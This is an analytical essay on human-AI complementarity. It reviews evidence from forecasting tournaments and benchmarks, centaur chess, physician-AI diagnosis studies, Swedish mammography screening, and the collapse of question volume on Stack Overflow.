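People and bots compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In July, Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten) that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. By 20 August, a bot was in first place and AI held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) by de Neufville, who works with Preseen. AI systems finished first and second in September, the first time an AI had won, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

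Luck has a large effect on rankings based on fifty questions. Only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer Cup. The result is stronger evidence that AI is among the leaders than that it has overtaken them.

The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

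The human forecasts in that comparison date from July 2024, so the Institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare the superforecasters with AI systems that answered later questions. It acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable over time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams usually do better, and hardly updated their forecasts. Both points are fair, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the result.

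The Metaculus comparison has neither problem, because its Pros make new forecasts each season and can talk to one another, so it is the stronger evidence that AI has drawn level. But its questions resolve within months, so it cannot show how AI and people compare on events decades away.

### What a human forecast still adds

When a group averages a human forecast with an AI's, the weight on the human one measures people's influence, as in a DeGroot consensus.

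*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) estimated such weights for an AI system built at the investment firm Bridgewater by finding the mix of the AI's forecast and the market price that gave the lowest Brier score. The first set of questions came from ForecastBench. The second, harder set covered 322 heavily traded markets, with forecasts on five dates for each.

| Questions | AI alone | Market price alone | Best mix | Weight on the price |
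|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.14 |
| 1,610 from busy markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.67 |

On the busy markets, the best mix of the market price and the AI's forecast gave the price two thirds of the weight, and it beat both the price and the AI alone. If the price was 40% and the AI's forecast was 70%, the mix gave about 50%. On the ForecastBench questions, adding the price to the AI's forecast did not help. The scores are for questions that were not used to set the weights, so the "best" mix can do worse than the AI alone.

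The weight of 0.14 probably understates what people contributed, because the AI in the table had apparently already used the market price. It scored 0.075. In another test on the same questions, the AI also scored 0.075 with the price, but 0.085 without it. The estimate of the weight is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.58, and the market price isn't a purely human forecast because bots trade too.

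Combining forecasts without suitable weights can reduce accuracy. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared people's and AI models' rankings of business ventures with the ventures' later performance. Combining the ranking from the best AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the best human's less accurate ranking gave a correlation of 0.67 with the actual results, lower than the AI achieved alone. People and AI might still have done better if they had worked together on each ranking.

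### Shared errors

A person's forecast adds little if the AI makes the same mistakes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between the errors of people and OpenAI's GPT-5 on ForecastBench questions. The combined forecasts were barely more accurate than recalibrated human forecasts alone. Telling GPT-5 to argue against its first view, or to use different information, rarely made its errors complementary to people's.

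The exact figure is unreliable because the human forecasts in that study have a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice the error from answering 50% every time. On forecasts of social science experiments, the correlation was only 0.22. One prompt asking for contrarian reasoning made the correlation negative and cut the combined error by about 6% compared with the recalibrated human forecasts. People were much more accurate than GPT-5 on that task, so adding its forecasts could help only a little.

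AI systems from different companies also share errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for forecasts on 568 Metaculus questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for pairs of people in earlier research. If three forecasters are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts cuts the squared error by about 15% when the correlation is 0.77, but by 53% when it is 0.2.

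Some of this correlation comes from the events themselves. When something with a 10% chance happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, even if they never shared information. The gap between 0.77 and 0.1–0.3 may therefore exaggerate how alike the models are, unless the earlier research measured people on similar questions. The models are also old, and Spiro gave them no search tools.

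A forecaster can improve a combined forecast without being the group's most accurate member. In tests on Metaculus questions, *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that Grok 4 ranked only third alone but was the hardest model to replace in the best combination, because its errors were the least like the other models'. Similarly, a person slightly less accurate than the best AI can improve the combined forecast by noticing what the AI models all miss.

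People may lose that advantage if they all consult the same AI, even if its advice makes each of them more accurate. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which AI advice did improve individual accuracy. Spiro looked for signs of AI's influence in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The community's forecasts moved towards those the models later produced, but the actual outcomes could explain the whole shift. Spiro's study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and its second measurement came just months after the launch, so it is weak evidence about forecasters in 2026.

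### The copier objection

ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before each market forecast is due. An AI could therefore do well by repeating what traders already think. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 sets of forecasts on the benchmark, nearly all by AI. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Both beat the market when tested separately from the rest. Testing them separately is reasonable because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

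Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price they were shown, but the test used the benchmark's scoring rule, which compares each forecast with the price on the due date. That price is ten days newer than the one shown, and more accurate. When measured against the price entrants saw, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries (75%) did no better than an entry that copied it. The objection still holds for most systems, but less strongly than the headline figure suggests.

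ForecastBench's own simple AI models forecast better when they were given the market price. On a scale where 100 is perfect and always forecasting 50% earns 50, Dominus found that they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price exactly would have earned 70.9.

Better-equipped systems rely less on market prices. Alur and colleagues' system, which had web search but no access to prices, scored 0.085 on the 76 ForecastBench market questions, while the market scored 0.096. It also scored 0.100 against the market's 0.111 on 64 live markets that closed in August 2025, though this difference could be due to chance. The simple models in ForecastBench's test had no news search, so the price substituted for news as well as for judgment.

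Some capable AI systems still rely on market forecasts. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI matched the market on US interest-rate decisions, but its output stated that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Superforecasters were more confident than the market before the September 2025 decision, and they were right. But if the market's forecast is 92% and a superforecaster's is 100%, being right improves the Brier score by only 0.0064, so one such success is little evidence of skill.

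People also rely on market prices. The superforecasters on ForecastBench saw them, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. It makes sense for forecasters to use other people's knowledge, but the practice becomes a problem if everyone relies on the price and too few people do the research that makes it accurate.

### If the people behind the price left

The busy markets in the Bridgewater study give a rough idea of how much accuracy would be lost immediately without the market price. The combined forecast's Brier score would rise from 0.106 to the AI's 0.126, or by 19%. Newer AI systems would presumably lose less.

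Markets would still have prices if only bots traded, but the prices might respond to news more slowly. Suppose each bot gives 80% of the weight to yesterday's price and 20% to its own research, and today's price is the bots' average forecast. News that should raise the probability by ten points would raise the price by two points on the first day and by a total of 6.7 points after five days. If the bots only copied yesterday's price, the news would never affect the price.

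A real market rewards traders for correcting a price that lags behind new information. A bot that relied on its own research could buy while the contract was cheap and profit when other traders caught up. Independent research could continue without people, as long as the profits covered its cost. Errors that all the bots share would be harder to correct, because no trader would see a reason to bet against them. A community median like Metaculus's offers no trading profits to the first forecaster who notices a mistake.

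Bots already compete for those profits. A company founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. The founder did not expect to repeat this, because the AI had taken most of the easy money and similar systems were competing for the rest. Astral Codex Ten explains that a skilled person may need hours to find and analyse one mispriced market, while an AI can bet on hundreds a week. Bots could therefore make research unprofitable for people, although one trader's success does not show how much of the market's money comes from bots.

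People show little sign so far of leaving forecasting tournaments. Metaculus counted 551 participants in its summer 2025 Cup, 539 in the autumn and 1,130 in spring 2026. Of these, 51, 42 and 54 answered more than three quarters of the questions. Its separate AI tournament grew from 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025 to 274 in summer 2026. Prediction markets also grew into a multibillion-dollar industry.

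These figures don't show how many independent human judgments remain. De Neufville writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and add to their analysis. A person who submits an AI's forecast unchanged still counts as a human participant. New traders might also come mainly to bet on sport, while people who research elections or wars might leave because bots take the profits first.

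### Questions, disputes and decisions

People can shape a forecast without estimating a probability. Metaculus's question writers choose the events and define what counts as a yes. On ForecastBench, software generates half the questions from data series and takes the rest from other platforms. Good Judgment objects that this yields questions few decision makers need to answer, such as whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. It takes its own topics from decision makers and uses AI to help write questions and reports, but keeps people involved in client forecasts. Good Judgment again argues for combining superforecasters with AI in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

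The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than who answers it. Alexander asked two AI systems for the probability that the US rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040, and they answered 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster answered between 5% and 10%, depending on how to read an ambiguity in the question. That 5-point range is wider than the 1.8-point gap between the two AIs.

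Someone also has to decide the outcome when a question's wording turns out to be unclear. In spring 2026, Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its bot tournament. On prediction markets, such rulings decide who gets paid, and Astral Codex Ten describes traders who look for questions whose literal terms differ from their obvious meaning. An AI could make these rulings too, but if the same model also made the forecasts, it might misread a question the same way both times and mark its own mistake as correct.

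AI has made forecasts much cheaper. One AI produced the infection forecast in five minutes for $8, citing 212 sources, while a team of human superforecasters might need weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. A small charity can now pay for forecasts that only large institutions could once afford. De Neufville argues that a single probability is seldom enough for a decision, because people also need to know why an event is likely and what would change its chances. AI can answer many of these questions, but someone still has to decide which possibilities are worth exploring.

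People can also ignore the forecast. Alexander asked the same two AI systems about a US–China treaty to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave it chances of 1% and 2.2%. His movement was putting money and effort into achieving such a treaty, and he admits on Astral Codex Ten that he rejected the forecast the first time it seriously challenged his worldview.

The campaign may be worth funding even if the 2% forecast is accurate. A small chance of success can justify a large effort if success would be valuable enough, and the chance may depend on how many people try. A funder who backed only projects that an AI rated as likely to succeed would be letting the AI choose the goals as well as predict the results.

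## When people still improve the result in medical diagnosis and chess

On busy prediction markets, a mix of the market price and an AI's forecast was more accurate than either alone. This is an example of complementarity, in which people and AI do better together than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call this synergy and distinguish it from augmentation, which requires only that people do better with AI than without it. A hospital might find that AI improves its doctors' diagnoses, but that the AI alone is more accurate still. The hospital would then have no reason based on accuracy to keep doctors in the decision.

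### Different errors and well-placed trust

People and AI can do better together than either does alone (complementarity) only if they make different errors, because neither can correct a mistake that both make. When they disagree, a person or a rule must also pick the right answer often enough.

Suppose a doctor and an AI diagnose the same 100 patients. The AI diagnoses 90 correctly and the doctor 70. The doctor correctly diagnoses six of the ten patients the AI gets wrong, and the AI correctly diagnoses 26 of the 30 the doctor gets wrong. Whether the doctor improves on the AI's result depends on which of its diagnoses the doctor overrules.

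| Doctor overrules the AI when only the doctor is right | Doctor overrules the AI when only the AI is right | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 90 |
| 6 of 6 | 0 of 26 | 96 |
| 5 of 6 | 3 of 26 | 92 |
| 5 of 6 | 13 of 26 | 82 |

The doctor is much less accurate than the AI but can still raise the total to 96. If the doctor catches five of the AI's errors but also overrules it in half the cases where only the AI is right, the total falls to 82.

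More generally, let x be the share of cases that only the doctor gets right and y the share that only the AI gets right. Let r be how often the doctor's answer prevails when only the doctor is right, and s how often the doctor's answer prevails when only the AI is right. The pair's accuracy is then the AI's accuracy plus r × x, minus s × y. The doctor improves on the AI only if r / s is greater than y / x. In the example, y / x is 26 / 6, so the doctor's answer must prevail more than 4.3 times as often when only the doctor is right as when only the AI is right.

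### Chess teams

Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The following year, he played Veselin Topalov in a match where both players could consult a chess program. From 2005, online "freestyle" tournaments allowed any combination of players and programs. Amateurs skilled with chess software won the first tournament, ahead of grandmasters.

The winners' skill was mostly in managing the programs. The economist Tyler Cowen recalls in Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) that the person usually decided which program to follow when programs disagreed. People could also save computing time by ruling out some moves, according to Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages* (2013).

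According to that article, which draws on Cowen, a person with a computer was generally better than a computer alone over a 90-minute game in 2008, but this was increasingly untrue by 2013. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, a program playing alone came first and the best human-computer team came third. People therefore probably stopped improving the result in games of this length between 2008 and 2017, 11 to 20 years after Deep Blue's victory.

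The size of the teams' earlier advantage is unclear. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a newer program to evaluate 850 tournament performances by freestyle teams between 2005 and 2008 and 849 by computers alone. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the moves the newer program rated best, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'.

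Some players dispute that the human contribution has ended. Kasparov said in 2017 that a team with the right operator could still beat the best computers. The strongest case comes from correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs. *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the world champion Jon Edwards, who argues that computers plan poorly. In one game, which ended in a draw, Edwards took 38 moves to force his opponent to advance a pawn by one square, and he believes no computer would have found the sequence. Another participant points out that Edwards's only wins in the championship final came from one opponent's input error and another's withdrawal.

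Draws are now the normal result at this level. An anonymous poster in the forum thread *ELO rating* counted 126 draws and no decisive games in the correspondence world championship that started in 2022. These draws don't settle the dispute, because a team could play better than its program and still fail to beat an opponent who makes no serious mistakes. A fairer test, suggested by a LessWrong commenter, would match Edwards and his computers against a novice operating a standard program.

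People once contributed by knowing which chess program to trust, but computers have since taken over this job too. Cowen describes a Google DeepMind system that combines up to ten chess-playing AIs with different strategies and switches between them when one gets stuck. It played better than DeepMind's AlphaZero alone.

In *Gwern about centaurs*, another LessWrong discussion, the writer Gwern predicts that no useful combination of people and machines will last more than ten years. One reply objects that chess is a poor guide to other work because it has a limited set of moves and players can see the whole board. Medicine is a good test of this objection because doctors often have incomplete information and many possible diagnoses.

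### Groups of physicians and language models

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used a formula to decide how much weight to give each group member's answers. They took 2,133 written cases and 40,762 physicians' answers from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses. The formula combined the answers of up to five physicians with those of one model or all five.

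A diagnosis earns one point for first place on a member's list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The formula multiplies these points by a weight based on how accurate that kind of member was on other cases. Suppose two models each have a weight of 1 and a physician has a weight of 0.5. One model lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second. The other lists heart failure first and the clot second. The physician lists only the clot.

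| Diagnosis | Score from the two models | Score with the physician |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 1 | 1 |
| Heart failure | 1 | 1 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 1 | 1.5 |

The physician has the lowest weight but breaks the tie among the three diagnoses. Wrong answers tend to scatter across thousands of possible diseases, so even a weak member of the group can help the right answer stand out.

Single physicians left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 49% of cases, single models in 34% to 54%, and groups of five physicians in only 22%. When a model missed the diagnosis, a single physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five listed it 55% to 65% of the time. By these figures, the best model listed the correct diagnosis in 66% of cases, and either it or a single physician did in about 76%.

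Adding one physician improved every model's results, and adding more improved them further. Mixed groups did better than groups of only physicians or only models. The models agreed with one another more often than with physicians, especially when the models were wrong, so a physician often added more new information than another model.

The study is good evidence that complementarity existed, but weaker evidence that it still does. All five models date from early 2024 or earlier, and the best of them gained the least from human help. Zöller and colleagues also warn that the platform may have left out very difficult and very routine cases, so the gains in a real clinic could be smaller.

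Newer systems have a larger lead over individual doctors. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared the Doctorina system with eight physicians, who each handled 28 to 30 cases. Doctorina's first-choice diagnosis was correct more often than each physician's, by 7 to 47 percentage points. Physicians might still improve the result, because they may have been right about some of the cases Doctorina got wrong. Repeating Zöller and colleagues' experiment with current models would show how much a physician still adds.

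### When the doctor has the last word

In clinics, doctors usually see the AI's answer and decide whether to accept it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians and multiple-choice questions on skin disease. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

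However, the study's counts imply that the AI alone was right 87.5% of the time, and that at least one of the physician and the AI was right 94% of the time. Physicians who always chose the correct answer when either was right would have been more than six percentage points more accurate than the AI, but the physicians' actual choices were five points less accurate than the AI alone.

The formula from the worked example explains the loss. Of 736 answers, only the physician was right at first in 48, and only the AI was right in 171. The physicians therefore needed to stand by their answers at least 3.6 times as often when they were right as when they were wrong. They kept 65% of the 48 correct answers but rejected the AI's correct answer in 36% of the 171 cases, so the ratio was only 1.8. Compared with always following the AI, they gained 31 correct answers and lost 61. They also dropped six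 correct answers that matched the AI's.

The cited sources helped physicians accept good advice but made bad advice harder to resist. When the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the AI's answer in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source supported it.

Two randomised trials show a similar gap. *From Tool to Teammate* tested 70 clinicians, some of whom used an AI that compared its diagnosis with theirs and commented on the differences. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4.

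| Study | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 trial described by Sánchez | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The tests differ, so scores can only be compared within a row. The AI alone had the highest score in all three studies, though in *From Tool to Teammate* its lead over clinicians with AI could be due to chance. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also found that physicians who revised their diagnoses after seeing an AI's suggestions corrected only 35% to 47% of their initial errors.

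Earlier research found the same pattern in many other tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them before ChatGPT was widely available. They expressed each result in standard deviations, where a positive number means that people and AI together beat the better of the two working alone. The average was −0.23 overall, +0.46 when people were better than the AI, and −0.54 when the AI was better.

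In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, while people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help. On bird photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people lose much of their ability to supervise an AI as it becomes better than them at a task.

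People might learn to do better if they found out which answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the review and found that only ten included conditions with such feedback. Results averaged +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, the averages were +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. Feedback can also be slow in medicine, where a radiologist who misses a tumour may not find out for two years.

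### Fewer human readings in Swedish breast screening

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. European guidelines recommend that two people read each mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. The trial tested whether AI could safely replace many of the second readings.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues compared two ways of reading scans for cancer. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans scored 8 or above, but radiologists first looked at each scan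 without the marks.

The table's count of readings comes from Lång and colleagues and covers the first 80,000 women. The other results cover the whole trial. The number of cancers found comes from Sánchez, and the last three rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
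|---|---|---|
| Human readings per woman | 2.08 | 1.16 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

AI-supported screening found more cancers with 44% fewer human readings and without increasing false alarms. The difference in the number of cancers that appeared between screenings could be due to chance, but the results showed that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse by this measure. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

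AI support may not increase cancer detection everywhere. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) pooled 13 studies with 1.03 million screenings and found that AI-supported reading detected about as many cancers as two readers.

In Sweden, AI replaced the second reader for most women, but at least one radiologist normally still read every scan. Radiologists decided whom to call back for more tests, and could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues. The AI still influenced these decisions, because radiologists saw its risk score and had instructions to call back the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the alarm was obviously false. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, that 1% was about 400 women, and radiologists called back 861 in total. So the AI may have set the default for nearly half of the callbacks.

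The trial had no AI-only group, so it cannot show whether the remaining radiologist improved on the AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial that made this comparison. A radiologist and an AI together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while the AI alone found 2% fewer. The radiologist therefore appears to have added about 6% to the AI's detections, though the margins of error overlap. This is some of the best evidence that people still improve the result in a real clinical task.

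### Loss of skill

A doctor can correct an AI only by recognising what it missed, and regular use of AI may weaken that ability. Sánchez reviews the most direct evidence, a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres. The study measured how often they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies without AI. The doctors found at least one in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

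Losing skill is one explanation, but the study was not randomised, so the patients may also have differed between the two periods. It lasted only six months, too short to show whether any loss would persist. In a separate randomised trial, AI assistance raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A doctor who became less attentive when working without AI might still find more adenomas overall with it. Patients would be worse off when the system failed or missed something the doctor would once have noticed.

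Doctors can also become less effective while they are using AI. Sánchez describes an experiment where ten British breast-screening readers examined scans with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' typical detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The prompts therefore reduced x in the earlier formula, the share of cases that only the person gets right. The test was small and contained unusually many AI errors, so the effect in practice is probably smaller.

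Experience only partly protects doctors from wrong advice. In another experiment, radiologists saw diagnostic suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a clinical system would normally get wrong. Sánchez cites a study in which the same wrong advice did about as much harm whether doctors thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

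Hospitals could have doctors record their own answer before they see the AI's, or regularly work without it. This would keep doctors in practice and show how often they are right when the AI is wrong. It would also take up some of the time that AI saves.

### How long complementarity lasts

As AI improves, people have fewer errors to correct and more chances to do harm by overruling it. The table assumes that the doctor's accuracy stays at 70% overall and at 60% on the cases the AI gets wrong.

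| AI's accuracy | Cases only the doctor gets right | Cases only the AI gets right | Best possible joint accuracy | How much more often the doctor must prevail when right than when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 22% | 92% | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 6% | 26% | 96% | 4.3 times |
| 98% | 1.2% | 29.2% | 99.2% | 24 times |

If a doctor working with a 98% accurate AI caught every correctable error, the benefit would still be cancelled out if the doctor wrongly overruled the AI in one in 24 of the cases where only the AI was right. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study achieved a ratio of 1.8. Aggregation formulas like Zöller and colleagues' can keep human judgments useful for longer by weighting them correctly, but that weight would still shrink.

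People will keep an advantage for longer when they have information that the AI lacks. Zöller and colleagues gave physicians and models the same written cases, but at the bedside a doctor can also notice that a patient winces or seems afraid to answer in front of a relative. An AI that works only from the medical record misses these signs if nobody writes them down. This advantage would shrink if hospitals had AI systems examine and question patients directly.

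Complementarity is therefore a real but probably temporary reason to keep people involved in tasks where answers can be scored and people and AI see the same information. In chess it lasted for a decade or two after computers overtook the world champion. In medicine it could end sooner, because a small gain in accuracy has to justify a doctor's time, or later, because doctors can gather information that a chess player never needs. If people stop improving the result in most fields, that will support the disempowerment argument's premise that AI can substitute for people in most roles.

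Patients may want people to make some decisions even when human involvement no longer improves accuracy. A screening programme that calls back more women will usually find more cancers, but it will also frighten more healthy women and send them for unnecessary tests. How many false alarms are acceptable for each extra cancer found depends on what women want, which can't be determined from an AI's accuracy at reading scans.

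## Contributors and readers leaving Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Unlike a hospital, which can decide to keep its doctors involved in diagnosis, a website that depends on volunteers can't make them stay. For years, programmers who got stuck posted their questions on Stack Overflow, a public site launched in 2008 where other programmers answered them for free. Many now ask an AI assistant instead. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 70% of developers look for answers by asking AI, and 64% visit the site less for simple questions.

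Programmers are voluntarily withdrawing from Stack Overflow on a large scale. Most of them have a good reason to leave, because an AI assistant replies in seconds and does not close their question as a duplicate.

### How withdrawal can feed on itself

People who get an answer from an AI assistant don't need to visit the site the answer may have come from. Some visitors become contributors, so fewer visits eventually mean fewer contributors. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, warned of this in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*, and added that donations could fall too. Fewer contributors produce less new public knowledge, which makes the site less useful and sends more people to AI. AI models also have less new material to learn from.

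The loop can level off instead of ending in collapse. Suppose a site has 1,000 contributors, a tenth of them leave each year, and 100 readers become contributors to replace them. If AI diverts 8% of the readers, only 92 new contributors arrive each year. The number of contributors gradually falls to 920 and stays there, unless the loss of contributors drives away more readers.

That second effect is probably stronger on Stack Overflow than on Wikipedia. A Wikipedia article about the French Revolution remains useful if nobody edits it for a year, but a programmer with a new error message needs someone to reply. Stack Overflow therefore gets worse as soon as the people who answer questions leave.

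### The fall in questions

The first causal estimates appeared in 2023, when *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow with posts on four sites where ChatGPT should have mattered less. Two were the site's Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. The other two were about mathematics, which ChatGPT was still bad at.

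The method, difference-in-differences, assumes that all five sites would have followed parallel paths without ChatGPT. If Stack Overflow's posts had fallen by 20% and the other sites' by 5%, for example, the method would attribute a fall of about 16% to ChatGPT, because 0.80 / 0.95 is 0.84. The actual estimate was 15.6%. INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing* gives 25% within six months.

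In *Generative AI and UGC*, Burtch (2023) instead compared Stack Overflow with itself in the same months a year earlier, which allows for seasonal changes. In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) also examined developer communities on Reddit and found no evidence of a decline there. They suggest that social ties protected those communities. People who visit a forum partly for company still have a reason to come when AI can answer their questions.

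These early estimates cover only the start of the decline. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the following counts from the site's public database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The September figure is 99% below that of November 2022. Exact counts vary with the date of the query. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reported the July count in its title, but by October the count for that month had shrunk to 1,175. The database leaves out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete the old ones, so the true fall is probably steeper. The counts don't cover new answers or readers, and the site still has an archive of roughly 24 million questions and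 36 million answers.

Stack Overflow was already shrinking before ChatGPT. According to PPC Land, the number of questions asked each year fell from 2.18 million in 2016 to 1.34 million in 2022, or about 8% a year. It then fell to 109,000 in 2025, or about 57% a year. Unfriendly moderation may explain part of the earlier decline. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, in which 49% were closed, got no response or received negative scores without explanation.

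Moderation alone can't explain why the decline became so much faster after 2022. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extended the earlier trend for 30 programming languages and found that by November 2025 the number of questions was about 80% below it. AI is the most plausible cause of most of that gap, though it may have worked together with moderation, since people put up with an unfriendly site for longer when they have nowhere better to ask.

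### Easy and difficult questions

Stack Overflow's defenders argue that the public has lost little. In a reply reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company's head of community objected that critics mistake a change in how people reach knowledge for the loss of it. AI companies train their models on the site's answers, so an answer a volunteer wrote in 2015 may now help people who have never visited the site. On this view, AI has mostly taken over easy or repeated questions, and the difficult ones still reach human experts.

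Neha Sharma found that many routine questions appear to have moved to AI, while more novel ones still needed people (Knowledge at Wharton, *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*). *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) defends the value of crowd answers but cites studies in which AI could match or beat Stack Overflow's answers on compiler errors and privacy problems.

In the most detailed test, Han and colleagues used a language model to sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from 33% before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%.

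Although advanced questions made up a rising share of the total, their number may still have fallen because the total shrank so much. If the Python shares held across the whole site, advanced questions fell by 86%, from about 16,400 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025, and basic questions fell by about 99%, from 36,500 to 280.

The difficulty ratings are also uncertain. Han and colleagues checked the model's ratings against 124 questions on which four human raters had agreed, so they know less about its accuracy on borderline cases. Their other measure, which counts decision points in posted code, rose by only about 4.9% relative to its earlier trend.

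To see whether people had stopped asking repeated questions, Han and colleagues compared common subjects, on which AI models had plenty of training data, with rare ones. Common subjects lost share to rare ones, and Han and colleagues conclude that the decline in easy questions was concentrated in the common subjects. The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds, because the trend in the share of basic questions worsened by nearly the same amount in both groups (0.13 percentage points a week in common subjects and 0.11 in rare ones). Only the change in common subjects was statistically significant, but rare subjects have far fewer questions to measure, which may explain the difference.

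Votes suggest that useful questions disappeared as well. The 2023 study with the four comparison sites found no change in the votes posts received after ChatGPT's release. If mainly poor posts had disappeared, the average vote should have risen.

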